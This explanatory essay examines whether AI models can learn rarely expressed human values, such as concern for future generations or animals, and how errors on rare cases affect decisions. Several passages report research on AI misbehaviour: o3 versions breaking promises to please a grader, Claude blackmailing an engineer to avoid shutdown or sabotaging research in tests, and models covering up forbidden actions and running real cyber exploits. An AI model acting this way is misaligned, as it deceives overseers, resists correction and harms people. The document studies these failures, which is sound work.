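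The charity choices are harder to interpret because stories with randomly assigned universities raised the share of future-focused choices by more than 50 percentage points but barely changed the free-form answers. Looking at only one of these measures could lead to the wrong conclusion about what the stories taught the model. Both measure the assistant's own views, so neither shows whether the stories made the model better or worse at predicting how much people care.

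### Who does the writing

A small share of people write a large share of the text on websites. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analyzed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people posted on South Korea's largest news platform between 2008 and 2020. On average, the most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active 50% wrote 15%. The imbalance was greatest on political news and grew during presidential elections. Frequent commenters were also more likely to be hostile. These figures leave out everyone who read the news but never commented.

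Suppose the most active tenth of commenters write half of all comments, and 40% of them care about future generations, compared with 10% of other commenters. If people's comments reflect their views, 25% of comments would express this concern, although only 13% of commenters share it. If the most active commenters cared less than the others, the comments would understate the concern. A model can correct for this only if it can infer from the text who is writing and has some other evidence about people who write little.

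The imbalance may be worse for seldom-expressed values. Philosophers, activists and science fiction writers probably produce much of the writing about digital minds and the distant future, and their views may be unusual. Most writing about animals is more ordinary. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin and colleagues, 2022) measured which words appear in similar contexts across billions of English words from conversations, films, books and websites. Words for concern and importance were more closely associated with humans than with many other animals, and more closely with pets than with most other animals.

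A model trained on this text would probably learn that people care more about dogs than about pigs, which surveys also find. Philosophers who reject that ranking have written a lot, but their books are a tiny part of what people write. The method is crude, however, because a sentence arguing that pigs deserve care and one denying it both put "pig" near "care".

Whether it matters that a vocal minority stands in for everyone depends on what the model is for. If someone wants to know how Californians will vote on hens, it's a source of error. If she wants to know what Californians would think after careful reflection, the people who have already thought hard about hens may be a better guide than the average commenter. But they may also have thought hard because they already cared more than most people do, and a model can predict their writing well without working out whether that's the case.

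Surveys of random samples avoid much of this problem because they include people who would never write about the subject unprompted. A predictor needs evidence like Law and colleagues' survey of how far into the future Americans' concern extends. But one survey report is only a few thousand words in a training set of trillions. Americans also tend to underestimate one another's concern, so ordinary writing about what "most people" think may repeat that mistake far more often than it mentions the survey's result.

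## Whether common cases teach the rare ones

A predictor may not need much writing about people born in 2400 if caring about them is one case of a concern that shows up in everyday life. A woman who can't bear to see her neighbor in pain may feel the same way, for the same reason, about a stranger, a hen or a descendant. A predictor that has learned why she helps the neighbor would then have most of the information it needs about the others. De Font-Reaulx relies on a similar idea, but his formula doesn't supply how much a person values something for its own sake. The hope here is that common cases will supply that too.

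### Checking and transfer

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, described two ways to get an answer from a trained model. He called information accessible if people can get it in either way, and inaccessible otherwise.

A developer can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by checking each prediction against what she then says, but can't check a claim about what she is thinking this way. Christiano counted a claim as checkable if someone could test it even once during training. Experiments also let developers check predictions of what Alice would do in conditions that an experimenter can create.

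The other way is transfer: the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check may also correctly answer the ones they can't. For example, if the simplest way to predict tomorrow's events were an accurate physical simulation, someone could run the same simulation a month or a year ahead.

Christiano thought this kind of transfer was "kind of dicey". He didn't know whether it would reach the distant future, and he expected facts about things far away in space or time to be inaccessible, such as whether a plan will lead to human flourishing over the coming centuries. How much Alice cares about the people who will live then is a fact about Alice now, and we can ask her about it. But if she never makes a choice that affects those people, nobody can check the model's estimate against what she does, and what she says may not match what she would give up for them. The estimate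 therefore depends largely on transfer.

### When transfer works

Suppose a vet has given painkillers after surgery to thousands of dogs, cats and rabbits, and someone brings in a ferret for surgery, the first she has treated. Her record fits the rule that she gives painkillers to every animal she operates on, but it also fits the rule that she gives them only to dogs, cats and rabbits. The first rule is simpler, so a predictor that favors simple rules will predict that she gives the ferret painkillers, and it will probably be right.

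Suppose an aquarium sends her an octopus. "Every mammal" and "every animal" are about equally simple rules, and both fit her record, so the predictor's answer depends on which one its training method favors. A single parrot among her patients would have ruled out "every mammal", but "every animal with a backbone", which excludes the octopus, would still fit.

Learning from common cases transfers well to rare ones when the rule that correctly describes a person is also the simplest rule that fits her ordinary behavior. It transfers badly when another rule fits that behavior just as well, and worse still when another rule fits it better.

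### Suffering that counts less with distance

Two rules that might describe people are "suffering counts" and "suffering counts less the further away it is". Both imply that a man will help a neighbor who has fallen off a ladder and won't kick a dog. But people favor those near them, so the second rule usually predicts their behavior better.

Suppose a man receives equal numbers of requests for help from neighbors, from people elsewhere in his country and from people abroad. Each request would require the same sacrifice from him and relieve the same amount of suffering. He agrees to 60% of requests from neighbors, 50% from elsewhere in the country and 40% from abroad. A predictor that uses the first rule gives every request a 50% chance of a yes, while one that uses the second can give each group its true probability. By the gain formula, the second rule gains 0.020 nats on each request from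 a neighbor or from abroad and nothing on the others, or about 0.013 nats per request on average. Under the Bayesian information criterion, roughly 200 requests are enough to justify the extra parameter, compared with 3.8 million choices for the concern for old forests.

The predictor would therefore learn the discount for distance long before it learned most seldom-expressed values. It would then apply the discount to cases it has never seen. The man's odds of agreeing fall by a third with each step outward, but his record doesn't show how many steps away people in 2400 are. If they are one step further away than people abroad, he would agree to help them 31% of the time, and if they are ten steps further, about 1% of the time.

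Even if the predictor correctly predicts what he would do, it may not have learned what he values. He may think it right to put his neighbors first, as most parents do with their own children. Or he may think distance shouldn't matter, and be ashamed of how little he does for strangers. His choices would be the same in both cases, and also if he cared equally about everyone but doubted that help sent abroad arrives.

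Philosophers disagree about which attitude is correct. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that our duty to save a child dying in another country is just as strong as our duty to save one drowning in a nearby pond. Others reply that special concern for family and neighbors is part of a good life, not a weakness. Many people find Singer's argument convincing and still give very little to strangers.

Some behavior is evidence of whether people endorse the discount. A man who sets up a monthly payment to a charity abroad because he knows he'll ignore individual appeals probably considers his neglect a failing, as does one who writes that he feels guilty about it. But many people have never considered whether they endorse the discount, and working out what they would decide improves a model's predictions very little.

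### How many labeled examples it takes

A developer could instead ask people which outcomes are good and train a model on their answers. These answers, called labels, are expensive to collect. A second reviewer of *Alignment By Default* restated Wentworth's argument as a claim about how many labels a system needs.

The reviewer imagines an AI that has to predict a long series of observations and only occasionally receives a label. Learning a complicated labeling rule from labels alone takes many labels. But the rule may be simple to state using concepts that describe whatever produces the observations. The AI can then learn those concepts from the observations and needs far fewer labels to learn the rule.

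A standard result in learning theory shows how large the saving can be. Suppose the labels contain no errors, and the learner considers 2^*b* possible rules, one of which is true. It takes *b* bits to specify one of these rules. To be at least 1 − δ sure that any rule that fits all the labels is wrong in no more than a share ε of cases, the learner needs at most

(*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labels. Say the rule takes 1,000 bits to specify from raw data but only 10 bits in terms of concepts that the predictor already has. With ε and δ both at 5%, the number of labels falls from about 13,900 to about 200.

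There is some evidence that earlier training can leave a model with less to learn. Marosi and Antal's most advanced chess models learned the rule about check with a small fraction of the data that a new model needed. Alizadeh and colleagues cite research in which pretrained models, given enough attempts at a problem, matched or beat versions with further training, which suggests that the pretrained models already had much of the ability. They also point out that the usual ways of training a model to judge answers all depend on labels from people or from language models standing in for them.

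The reviewer concluded that natural abstractions can lower the number of labels a developer needs but "cannot lower it to zero". The developer also needs an account of how the labels relate to what people value, and that account can be wrong.

The guarantee has a more serious weakness for seldom-expressed values because it limits only the average error over cases like the labeled ones. If one case in 10,000 involves the distant future, a rule that is wrong about every one of them has an error of only 0.01%, far below the permitted 5%. Ruling it out with randomly chosen cases requires setting the permitted error, ε, below 0.01%, which takes about 99,000 labels even for the 10-bit rule.

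Choosing the cases deliberately takes far fewer labels. If the only question left is whether suffering counts less when it is farther away, one reliable label about a distant case could be enough to answer it.

The reviewer also worried about explanations that fit everything anyone can observe but give disastrous answers about things nobody can observe. For example, an AI might conclude that its user's surroundings are staged, as in the film *The Truman Show*, and that the user is only pretending to be human and has completely alien values. Wentworth doubted that such explanations would cause much trouble, because they would lose influence whenever they predicted less accurately than their rivals. The reviewer replied that one irreversible mistake could be enough. An explanation that never predicts less accurately than its rivals wouldn't lose influence at all. This is true of some much more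 ordinary errors about values, such as attributing a donor's public gifts entirely to concern for reputation.

### Answers that trainers will believe

Another problem Christiano raises is that a model trained to answer questions may learn to give whatever answers its trainers will believe. This problem is worse where behavior is least informative, because reliable labels are hardest to get there.

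Suppose a developer wants a model to tell her whether Alice is really happy. The model probably represents a lot about Alice's state of mind, since this helps it predict what she says, but it would need extra machinery to put that information into words. It could instead predict which answer the developer would find most convincing, which requires only the ability to predict people that it already has. This second strategy would also score at least as well in training, because the model could give true answers wherever the developer can check and plausible ones everywhere else. Very careful checking might make the two strategies score equally, but then training wouldn't determine which one the model learned.

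*Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer on Christiano's idea, describes a model that correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The model predicts this because Bob refuses every third day and today is a third day. But the explanation "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more convincing, so a person rating explanations might reward it instead.

The same mistake can happen with questions about values. Americans tend to underestimate one another's concern for future generations, so American raters might mark down a model's accurate estimate of that concern because it seems too high. The model would then learn to underestimate it too.

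Christiano suggested some possible solutions. Working out the truth and then deciding what to say takes more computation than reporting the truth directly, so training that favors using less computation might favor honest answers. Developers might also use earlier versions of a model to help check later ones. He considered his argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that someone would find a way around it.

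Recent experiments show that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behavior that scores well, can push models toward pleasing whatever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. As long as the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intent behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents implying the reverse.

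Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Of the copies from late in training, the one that believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other 9%. For copies from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues warn that training on a wider range of cases may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards scores well on all of them.

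This experiment didn't include questions about what people value. But a developer who asks a model how much people care about the year 2400 can't check the answer, so she couldn't easily tell whether the model gave its best estimate or a guess at what she wants to hear.

### Early experiments on goals

Most experiments on how learned values extend to new cases, including the o3 experiment, test what a trained system does, not what it predicts people will do. They are evidence about which rule training selects when several rules fit the same cases. This evidence is relevant to predictors because they are trained too, but it can't show which rule is true of people.

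The best-known early example comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to get past enemies and obstacles and reach a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had earned as much reward in training as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

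The same thing happened in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Later, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

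*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any kind of learning system. Under its definition, the system can pursue the intended goal in the new setting but behaves consistently with a different goal. *CoinRun* (2023) explored a remedy in which a system learns several reward functions that fit its training, instead of only one.

A predictor could learn a discount for distance in a similar way to "go right", as a rule that works well on ordinary cases. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it elsewhere. Small variations helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese's position varied within a region in one corner during training, the agent kept heading for that corner unless the region was quite large. These were different games,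 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few very different cases can teach more than many slightly different ones. Evidence about concern for people in the next town may therefore be a poor substitute for even a little evidence about concern for people in 2400.

However, the researchers could correct the agent because they knew where they had put the coin, whereas people don't agree on how much their concern for the year 2400 should resemble their concern for their neighbors.

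### Reasons as well as actions

Experiments on current language models suggest that explanations transfer much better than examples of behavior alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from doing harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions across the three tests for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, after different kinds of further training.

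| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

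In every example of the first kind, the AI did the right thing in a situation much like the test, but training on these examples had only a small effect. Adding the reasoning had a much larger effect. The AI never faced a dilemma itself in the advice conversations, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

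In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, but this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Their explanation is that the original safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in unfamiliar dilemmas where the model could act on its own, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. In one test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so the good conduct it had learned was partly tied to that name.

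The vet example suggests that stated reasons help because thousands of good actions can fit many different rules, and a reason eliminates most of those rules. If predictive models learn in a similar way, they should learn more about how far people's concern extends from text in which people explain why they helped a stranger than from a record of their donations.

But people's explanations are less reliable than the ones in this experiment. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19%. People have no comparable document that sets out their values, and a man who explains why he gave to a local hospital may be justifying a choice he made out of habit. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests cover a limited set of situations.

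Models have also misbehaved outside such tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So training can generalize well when someone can measure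 the behavior and keep trying until it improves. Public benchmarks already existed for these failures, but a developer who wanted to improve a model's predictions of how much people care about digital minds would first need a trustworthy way to score them.

### Which values change together

If concern for strangers comes from the same source as concern for neighbors, strengthening one in a model might strengthen the other. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained separate copies of four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values in their main comparison. They then tested each copy on all 66 values they had taken from Anthropic's constitution, in scenarios where two values conflicted.

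They measure transfer as the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If a model acted on a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and training it on a different value raised this to 80%, the transfer is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. A negative figure means the training made the model less likely to act on the value it wasn't trained on.

The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing a model's internal activity when it acted on each value predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest score this kind of comparison could have reached was about 0.89, so even the better method missed a lot. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

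"Care about suffering nearby" and "care about suffering in 2400" sound alike, but these results suggest that the resemblance is weak evidence that a model will learn them together. A second finding fits Wentworth's theory better. The pattern of similarities between values was alike across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so different models may organize values in much the same way. They might still share the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from similar text.

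Models can also learn individual preferences between values without learning what follows from them. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), small language models learned to rank one value above another, such as honesty above autonomy, with at least 98% accuracy in several languages. They mostly kept to these rankings on 60 dilemmas written by people. Adding and subtracting the changes that training had made to the model could even reverse a ranking. But a model that puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should also put honesty above autonomy, and combining the changes for the first two rankings in this way gave close to random results on the third.

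A more direct test would be to train a predictor on people's choices about cases close to them and test it on distant ones. Law and colleagues' experiments on saving lives in the future would suit this well. Researchers could train a predictor on the choices about people living 100 or 1,000 years from now, then measure how well it predicted the same participants' choices about people living 100,000 years from now. To find out whether the participants stood by giving future lives less weight, the researchers would have to show them their choices and ask.

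## What happens when a predictor's picture of values guides decisions

How accurate a predictor needs to be on distant cases depends on what people use it for. Training weights errors by how often they occur, rather than by how much is at stake when someone uses the predictions to make a decision. A model that does better than another in training can therefore be worse for guiding decisions.

### Frequency and stakes

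Suppose a value affects one choice in 10,000, and two models estimate what people want. Each estimate's error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on common choices | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Error on choices the rare value affects | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average error, weighted by frequency | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Average error if 90% of the stakes rest on the rare value | 0.721 | 0.092 |

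Model A has the lower average error when errors are weighted by frequency. Its error on the rare value is very large but adds only 0.8 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00008, to the average. The gain formula likewise includes how often a value changes behavior but not how much the value ought to count.

Suppose an AI uses one of these models to make a decision, and 90% of what is at stake depends on the rare value. Model A's error is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.721, and Model B's is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.092. Model B has the lower error whenever the rare value accounts for more than about 1.4% of the stakes.

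An error does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes a driver choosing between a road that always costs 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. With the line that fits the cost data best, the driver switches roads at about 4 on the weather scale, but the right place to switch is about 1. A line that fits much worse puts the switch in the right place and so leads to better decisions. Likewise, an AI that books train tickets can be badly wrong about how much people care about octopuses without making anyone worse off.

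The harm can be much greater if an AI searches hard for the best plan. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose goal includes only some of the things people value, when all of them compete for the same resources. It proves that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, everything missing from the goal ends up at its minimum. For instance, if the goal leaves out wetlands, the AI could use any remaining wetland to produce more of something the goal includes.

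Underestimating a value can be less damaging than leaving it out. Suppose people's welfare from 100 hectares is 0.9 ln(farmland) + 0.1 ln(wetland), so the best plan keeps 10 hectares of wetland. An AI that gives wetland a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1 keeps one hectare, and an AI that leaves wetland out keeps none. But if each extra hectare of wetland were worth as much as the last, and the same were true of farmland, both AIs would drain the whole wetland.

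*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an AI whose goal includes all the same things people care about, and finds conditions under which that goal can still be catastrophic. In a simpler example from the paper, the AI ranks highest the state that people rank lowest. With weak optimization, the AI's choices are spread over many states, but as optimization gets stronger, they concentrate on the worst one. The paper proves that such goals are possible but doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

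### Decisions that rest on rare values

A powerful AI, or a government that uses one, might make many decisions in which the far future or an unfamiliar kind of mind matters most, whereas most people never make such a decision.

Settling space is one example. Early rules about who may claim a planet, and what they may do there, could affect far more people than are alive now. Creating digital minds is another, because a company that can copy a mind a million times could decide how to treat all the copies at once. People might also use AI to design institutions meant to last for centuries, such as a world government. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, cites early decisions about space and global governance as examples in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He thinks wrong answers could be catastrophic if they became permanent or went uncorrected for long enough.

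Christiano describes the opposite situation in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. If no small number of decisions matters much, good average performance is enough. Developers can keep retraining the AI on the decisions it actually faces, and it will adapt before its mistakes add up to much. He proposes that its total loss, compared with an AI that wants the right things, should grow no faster than

ρ*k*√*T*,

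where *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can matter, and *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect. If ρ and *k* are both 1, and we ignore constant factors, a million decisions lose at most 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit each. But if one of those decisions could matter as much as the other 999,999 combined, the limit would be about a billion units, which is no reassurance at all.

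Christiano's argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. Retraining won't fix a mistake about a seldom-expressed value if nobody can recognize the mistake. He notes that small decisions can also be dangerous in combination, if things get worse over thousands of steps that people don't understand.

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority, would say that the values people seldom act on are often the ones that matter most. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion people are still to come, or 12,500 for every person alive today. If they matter as much as we do, even a small change in how their lives go could outweigh anything that happens this century.

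One objection is that hardly anyone can predict what an action will do in a thousand years, so its expected effects on the far future may be small or impossible to estimate. This is convincing for most actions but weaker for a decision that would be very hard to reverse, although people would still need to know which option was better. Someone largely persuaded by the objection might give the far future only 5% of the weight in a decision about space, which is still above the 1.4% at which Model B becomes the better guide.

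### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest remedy is to weight rare cases more heavily in training. In the example, training would favor Model B if each choice affected by the rare value counted about 143 times as much as a common one. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, in which extra weight made up for rarity, suggest that this could work.

A similar method has already improved the supply of medicine in Sierra Leone, where the government gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children. Officials estimated that about 42% of requests from clinics and hospitals went unfilled, even though some had more than they needed. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues built a system to predict demand and allocate the stock (*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, 2026). Training gave extra weight to places that were likely to run short, because mistakes about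 well-stocked places mattered less. In five randomly selected districts, patients received an estimated 19% more of these medicines than they would have otherwise. The system had other new features, so the extra weight may account for only part of the gain.

*Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) reports that a related method improved wind power forecasts mainly in the rare but costly conditions when turbines cut off. The right amount of extra weight depended on the task, and the developers had to find it by trial and error.

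All these methods need someone to specify how bad each mistake is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that they assume the decision maker already knows which loss to minimize. Choosing the right loss can be hard even for medicine. Chung and colleagues note that one way to reduce the number of clinics that run out is to send nothing to a few of the busiest, so that all the others have plenty. For values, the seriousness of a mistake is itself in dispute. A developer who decides how heavily to weight choices about people in 2400 has already taken a position on how much those people matter.

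Giving rare choices extra weight also doesn't add evidence. A model trained on ten choices counted 143 times each still has only ten choices to learn from, and if two of them were careless, it will learn the carelessness too.

### Asking about chosen cases

Developers can get new evidence by asking people the right questions. Liu recommends collecting data where it could change the decision. In the road example, that means observing the uncertain road when the weather is near 1 on the scale, rather than above 4, where the right choice is already clear.

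Suppose an AI is advising on a seabed mine that would earn $10 million and wipe out a species of worm. The available evidence suggests that the public would give up between $2 million and $50 million to save the worm. Asking more people about dogs would hardly narrow this range. Asking whether they would give up $10 million addresses the decision directly, because the decision is the same whether the true figure is $12 million or $50 million.

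The answers have the same weaknesses as other surveys about nature, and having an AI write the questions adds another. Carlsmith points out that an AI might know how a person's answer would change depending on how it explained the situation, in which case it can't ask without influencing the result.

This method also depends on someone noticing the question. If every model the developer consults treats the worm as worthless, nothing will prompt her to ask about it.

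### Keeping several models of what people value

A developer could instead keep several models that fit the evidence but disagree about rare cases, and let the AI act only when the models agree. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose a version of this to stop AIs from changing their values dangerously when they encounter philosophical arguments. AIs with very different outlooks would form a parliament in which no member could act alone, and the parliament could act only with a high level of agreement.

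A small test uses three copies of GPT-4, an older model. One is trained to reason like a utilitarian, one to follow strict moral rules and one to use common sense. The experimenters give them fake evidence that humans believe early death is bad only because of evolution. The three copies then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. If a killing requires a unanimous vote, one refusal prevents it.

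This protects people only if the members make different mistakes. If each of three models overlooks a value 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three overlook it only 0.8% of the time. If they all overlook it in the same cases, the figure is still 20%. Current models may be closer to the second case, since the ten models that Huang, Qin and colleagues tested on everyday dilemmas made almost identical choices. Training copies of one model to argue for different moral theories might not help much either, because they could all start with the same wrong estimate of how much people care about octopuses.

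Dale and Saad also warn about groupthink and collusion if the members can talk to each other, and suggest having them reason and vote separately. They acknowledge that the approach works less well where doing nothing is dangerous, as in highway driving. Doing nothing also favors existing practices, such as keeping hens in cages, whenever the models disagree about them.

### Leaving large choices for later

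An AI could also help with ordinary tasks while people postpone the decisions that depend most on values they seldom act on. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues for something like this in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He says that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that making today's best guesses permanent could preserve mistakes people can't yet see.

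The AI would then need to know how people want to reach a decision. In a discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggests learning values in two stages. The AI first learns what sort of life people want while they work out their values, such as a safe place to think and talk with others. It then learns their values only from lives like that.

Another participant replied that this assumes people are right about how they want to deliberate, which they may not be. The order in which people hear arguments could also affect what they conclude.

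Postponing a decision works only if everyone else postpones it too. If one country waits fifty years to decide how to settle space and another sends ships, the second country has decided for both. Waiting also harms some people, such as digital minds that already exist, who may have no say in how long the wait lasts.

### Learning all of human values, or enough to help

These remedies may be unnecessary if an AI can be useful and safe without an accurate picture of everything people value. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes ambitious value learning, in which an AI learns what someone wants over the very long term, from narrow value learning, in which it learns, for example, that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. An AI that succeeded at the ambitious kind could keep pursuing her goals after her death or, if humanity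 disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilization people would want.

Ambitious value learning has to cover population ethics, unfamiliar creatures and technologies that don't exist yet, and behavior provides the least evidence on these subjects. Narrow value learning mostly concerns things people do every day. *What is narrow value learning?* treats the difference as a matter of degree, since a system can learn someone's taste in food, her life goals, or anything in between.

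Christiano thinks narrow value learning could achieve more than it seems to. People have some fairly clear goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want, that would serve almost any long-term values. An AI that learned these goals could pursue them with great ingenuity and leave people to settle the harder questions themselves.

Carlsmith makes a related argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI optimizing extremely hard for even slightly wrong long-term values would produce a result roughly worthless to people. But he denies that a safe AI needs motives "we're happy to see optimized extremely hard". He argues that developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions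 safely and lets people shut it down or change its values.

The most important requirement for such an AI is that it refuse to do dangerous things, such as deceiving its developers or seizing power. Carlsmith thinks refusal tolerates more error in the AI's concepts than optimization does. An image classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognize nearly every cat, but a search for the image it rates most catlike might return something that looks nothing like a cat. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than trying to be as honest as possible. An AI whose concept of honesty differed slightly from hers might still rule out the same lies in every situation that matters.

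If this is right, an error of 0.8 about people in 2400 does little damage in an assistant that never acts on its own estimate of what they are worth. Carlsmith adds that unusual cases sometimes matter less because they are unusual. If someone values life, and a self-replicating computer pattern barely counts as alive, the pattern probably also has little of what she values about life. That seems reasonable for the computer pattern, but it doesn't apply to most of the concerns discussed here. Someone born in 2400, for example, will be as much a person as anyone alive today.

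Carlsmith argues that an imperfect picture of human values doesn't guarantee disaster, but he doesn't think this makes AI safe. An AI with a long-term goal might find a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

### People in control still have to choose

An obedient AI leaves the hard questions to the people who instruct it. If a government tells it to draft a treaty on settling space, officials have to decide how much the treaty should protect future settlers, alien microbes and digital minds. If they don't think to mention digital minds, the AI can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a bad treaty.

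The officials will probably ask the AI for advice, and they may rarely overrule it. In Sierra Leone, planners made the final decisions about where medicines went, but the overlap between their allocations and the system's recommendations ranged from 0.89 to 1, where 1 means they were identical. The planners had good reason to follow the recommendations, since the system worked well and they could check how much medicine patients used each quarter. Nobody will be able to check advice about the year 2400 this way. If an AI wrongly tells legislators that voters hardly care about future generations, and they believe it, the effect is much the same as if the AI had made the decision itself.

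An AI could also help people reason about such questions instead of only predicting their answers. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives several reasons for optimism, including that philosophy requires no experiments, so progress could be fast, and that AIs could probably copy whatever enables people to do it well. Carlsmith also expects advanced AIs to be able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse. He is less sure that they will be disposed to do it, because developers can't use experiments to check an AI's ethical reasoning.

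He thinks people can leave many of these questions until they have better AIs to help. Policy on settling space might wait, for example. Manipulation is more urgent, because people will be relying on AIs that could manipulate them while they work on the other questions. Brainwashing is easy to condemn, but it is much harder to say when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative, especially if the speaker can predict exactly how the listener will react. People have never dealt with an adviser like that, so their past behavior is little evidence of what they would want from one. So even an assistant that leaves every large decision to people needs to understand at least one value that they have had little chance to express.
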